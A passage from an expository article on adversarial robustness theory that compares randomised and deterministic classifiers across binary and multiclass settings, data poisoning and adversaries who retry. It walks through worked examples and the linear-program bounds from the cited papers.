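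This mixture has no matching penny gap. To fool a threshold classifier at a −1 input, the adversary has to raise p above t. The change that raises p the most fools every threshold classifier that any change can fool, so the adversary doesn't need to guess t. For a +1 input, the same is true of the change that lowers p the most. Without a gap, the risk of the mixture is just the average risk of the threshold classifiers, and at least one of them must be as good as the average. (If p has jumps and takes infinitely many values, the average can be lower than the risk of the original, which only strengthens the conclusion.)

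In the linear example, p is 1 where both classifiers answer +1, ½ where only one does and 0 elsewhere. There are two different threshold classifiers:

- With t below ½, the classifier answers +1 if either f₁ or f₂ does. It fails at all three −1 inputs, so its risk is ½.
- With t at ½ or above, it answers +1 only if both do. No permitted change makes both answer +1 at any of the −1 inputs, and both are safe at (0, 1), so its risk is 0.

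The average risk is ¼, the same as the mixture's. The second classifier makes no mistakes, so here combining the two original classifiers with an "and" works better than choosing between them by coin toss.

The three-point example works the same way. An even mixture of its two classifiers has a risk of ¾. A classifier that answers +1 if either of them does has a risk of 1. The two never both answer +1, so a classifier that requires both to do so always answers −1 and has a risk of ½.

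The replacement may lie outside the class the learner started with. In the plane, the inputs that both f₁ and f₂ label +1 form a wedge, which no linear classifier can have as its +1 region. A learner restricted to linear classifiers can still gain by randomising. But Gnecco Heredia and colleagues show that mixing finitely many classifiers has no advantage if, for any two permitted classifiers, the learner may also use their "either" and "both" combinations. This resolves most of the conflict between the theorems. Pydi and Jog allow practically any classifier, so their learner has no use for randomness. In the linear example, mixing helps because the learner is restricted to linear classifiers.

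For a finite mixture, the replacement is a weighted vote among the same classifiers, with a threshold that need not be one half. A mixture of M equally likely classifiers gives only M different voting rules. However, the vote has to run all M classifiers on every input, while the random version runs only one. Another common defence adds random noise to the input before classifying it. Its replacement answers +1 if a noisy copy of the input would be classified as +1 with probability above t. This slightly generalises randomised smoothing, an established method that sets t to one half.

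The replacement theorem doesn't cover an adversary that is penalised for moving inputs, and against such an adversary a mixture can be strictly better than every deterministic classifier. But a penalty on the share of inputs moved lowers the penalised error by at most λ. So if the learner may use any classifier, the best randomised one can beat the best deterministic one by at most λ.

Experiments have not settled how much mixing helps in practice. Pinot and colleagues trained a second network on attacks against an adversarially trained one and used the second network 20% of the time. They reported 55% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images, compared with 42% for the adversarially trained network alone. But Gnecco Heredia and colleagues cite later work by Dbouk and Shanbhag, which found both this training method and the 2021 method of Meunier and colleagues inadequate. Mixtures are difficult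 to attack well, and a weak attack makes a defence look stronger than it is. The replacement theorem also doesn't apply to CIFAR-10, because the dataset has ten classes.

### More than two classes

With three classes, a random classifier can beat every deterministic one, however rich the set of permitted classifiers. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues describe an example by García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim in which three equally common inputs, each from a different class, form a triangle. The adversary can move any two of them to the same point, but not all three.

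A deterministic classifier has to choose one label at each meeting place, so it fails on at least one input of every pair. At most one of the three inputs is safe, so the adversarial risk is at least 2/3. A random classifier can choose between the two relevant labels with equal probability at each meeting place and give the correct label wherever only one input can reach. The adversary then succeeds half the time on each input, so the risk is 1/2.

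The threshold argument fails because the adversary no longer has a single number p to push up or down. Moving the first input towards the second favours one wrong label, and moving it towards the third favours another.

Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification*, extended this example to any finite set of inputs. Let qᵢ be the probability that the classifier is right about input i after the adversary's most harmful change. If the adversary can move several inputs of different classes to the same place, their q's can't add up to more than 1, because the probabilities of the classifier's answers at that place add up to 1. Conversely, for any q's that respect all these limits, some classifier does at least as well. The best random classifier therefore solves

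maximise Σᵢ (share of input i) × qᵢ, with the q's of every such group adding up to at most 1

This is a linear program. The best deterministic classifier solves the same problem with every qᵢ equal to 0 or 1. In the triangle, the three limits are q₁ + q₂ ≤ 1, q₁ + q₃ ≤ 1 and q₂ + q₃ ≤ 1. Adding them and dividing by 2 gives q₁ + q₂ + q₃ ≤ 3/2, so no classifier can be right more than half the time. Setting every qᵢ to ½ reaches this bound.

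With two classes, each limit involves at most one input from each class. Linear programs of this form always have an optimal solution in zeros and ones, which confirms that randomising is then unnecessary. For more classes, the paper identifies two patterns, at least one of which must be present for randomising to help:

- A group of inputs of different classes in which every two can meet but the whole group can't, as in the triangle.
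- An odd ring of five or more inputs in which each can meet only its two neighbours, or the reverse pattern, in which each can meet all the others except its two neighbours.

In a ring of five equally common inputs, a deterministic classifier can protect at most two, because any three would include neighbours. Its risk is therefore at least 3/5, while a random classifier with q = ½ for every input has a risk of ½. Three classes are enough to label such a ring.

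Neither pattern guarantees that randomising helps. If one corner of the triangle makes up more than half the data, the best classifier always protects that corner and randomising gains nothing. The paper proves only that, when a pattern is present, some distribution of the data over the same inputs makes randomising worthwhile. Checking whether randomising would lower the risk by a given amount is computationally intractable in general.

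Whether randomising can help also depends on how the paper measures distance. In most of the CIFAR experiments, the adversary could change each pixel separately by up to a fixed amount, so the points it can move an input to form a box. If every two boxes in a group overlap, all of them share a point. This rules out the triangle, so randomising can help only if there are rings or their reverse patterns.

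Randomizing can reduce risk substantially in specially constructed cases. In one example, each of K classes has a single input, all equally common, and the manipulator can move any two inputs to the same point but never three. A deterministic classifier can protect only one input, so its risk is 1 − 1/K, while the random classifier's risk stays at ½. With ten classes, the risks are 0.9 and 0.5. The paper also constructs cases with many inputs per class, including some with box-shaped limits on manipulation, in which the difference comes as close to ½ as desired.

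All of this concerns finite sets of inputs whose probabilities the learner knows, and nobody seems to have measured how often the patterns occur among real images at realistic budgets. The calculations can also be delicate. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026) describes three inputs of different classes that can only just reach a common point. The lowest possible risk is then 2/3, but moving one class away by an arbitrarily small distance lowers it to 1/3. According to the paper, a robust classifier must give each class a probability of one third at the common point. However, a classifier that always gives the same answer also has a risk of 2/3, so this example doesn't support randomising.

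*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) extends the calculation to other losses. It shows that the lowest possible adversarial risk under the zero-one loss is also a lower bound for a model trained with cross-entropy.

Randomising has a clearer advantage against an adversary who corrupts the training data. If the adversary controls a share η of the examples, the lowest error a deterministic classifier can guarantee is η/(1 − η), and Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, proves that a randomised one can halve it. With η at 10%, these errors are 11.1% and 5.6%. Suppose two possible rules disagree only about one input, which makes up a ninth of honest data. Honest examples of this input are then 10% of the training set, and the adversary can add as many with the opposite label, so the learner can't tell which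 rule is right. If it always gives the same answer, it may be wrong every time this input appears, whereas a coin toss would be wrong only half the time. The replacement theorem doesn't help here, because the choice of deterministic classifier depends on the true distribution, which the learner can't identify from the corrupted data.

### Adversaries who can try again

Under adversarial risk, the adversary gets one attempt per input. This limit makes no difference for a deterministic classifier, because the definition already assumes that the adversary finds the most harmful change. Against a random classifier, an adversary that fails can send the same input again and may get a different draw. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, at least one of N attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ, which is 97% for s = ½ and N = 5.

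Gnecco Heredia and colleagues acknowledge this objection, which they attribute to a 2023 paper by Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, but they analyze only the average error rate. Their linear example shows that the benefit of randomizing can disappear with a second attempt. The even mixture of f₁ and f₂ can make a mistake on each of the three −1 inputs with probability ½. If the adversary needs only one success per input, its success rate after N attempts is ½ × (1 − 2⁻ᴺ). This is ¼ for one attempt but 3/8 for two, which is worse than the 1/3 of either linear classifier alone. With more attempts it approaches ½, while the wedge-shaped classifier still makes no mistakes.

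The learner could instead draw one classifier and keep it for a while. Resending the same input then achieves nothing, but the adversary can find out which classifier is in use. At (0, −2) it first tries the change that fools f₁ and, if that fails, the change that fools f₂, which must then work. At the other two −1 inputs, it succeeds only if the learner drew the weaker classifier. The overall success rate is (1 + ½ + ½)/6 = 1/3, the same as for a single linear classifier. In general, an adversary that can try every useful change against a fixed draw removes the whole matching penny gap, and the learner's risk is then the average risk of the classifiers in its mixture.

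How much this matters depends on what the adversary wants. A spammer sending a million advertisements cares about the share that arrives, which an average error rate measures. But an attacker trying to get one malicious file into a company needs to succeed only once, so a defence that stops half of all attempts barely delays them.

How much randomising helps also depends on what the adversary loses when it fails. An adversary that succeeds with probability s on each attempt fails (1 − s)/s times on average before it first succeeds, which is once if s is ½ and nine times if s is 0.1. If each failure loses it an account or exposes it to prosecution, nine failures may outweigh the gain from the attack. The game of Dritsoula and colleagues includes a penalty for being detected, and their random threshold relies on it. If failure carries no penalty, as when a spammer tests messages on a copy of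 the filter, randomising offers little protection.

A learner can also remove the randomness from an existing random classifier. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) studies classifiers that add random noise to their inputs. It proves that if the learner fixes enough random draws in advance, the resulting deterministic classifier has, with high probability, a closely related adversarial loss. Resending the same input to this classifier always gives the same answer.
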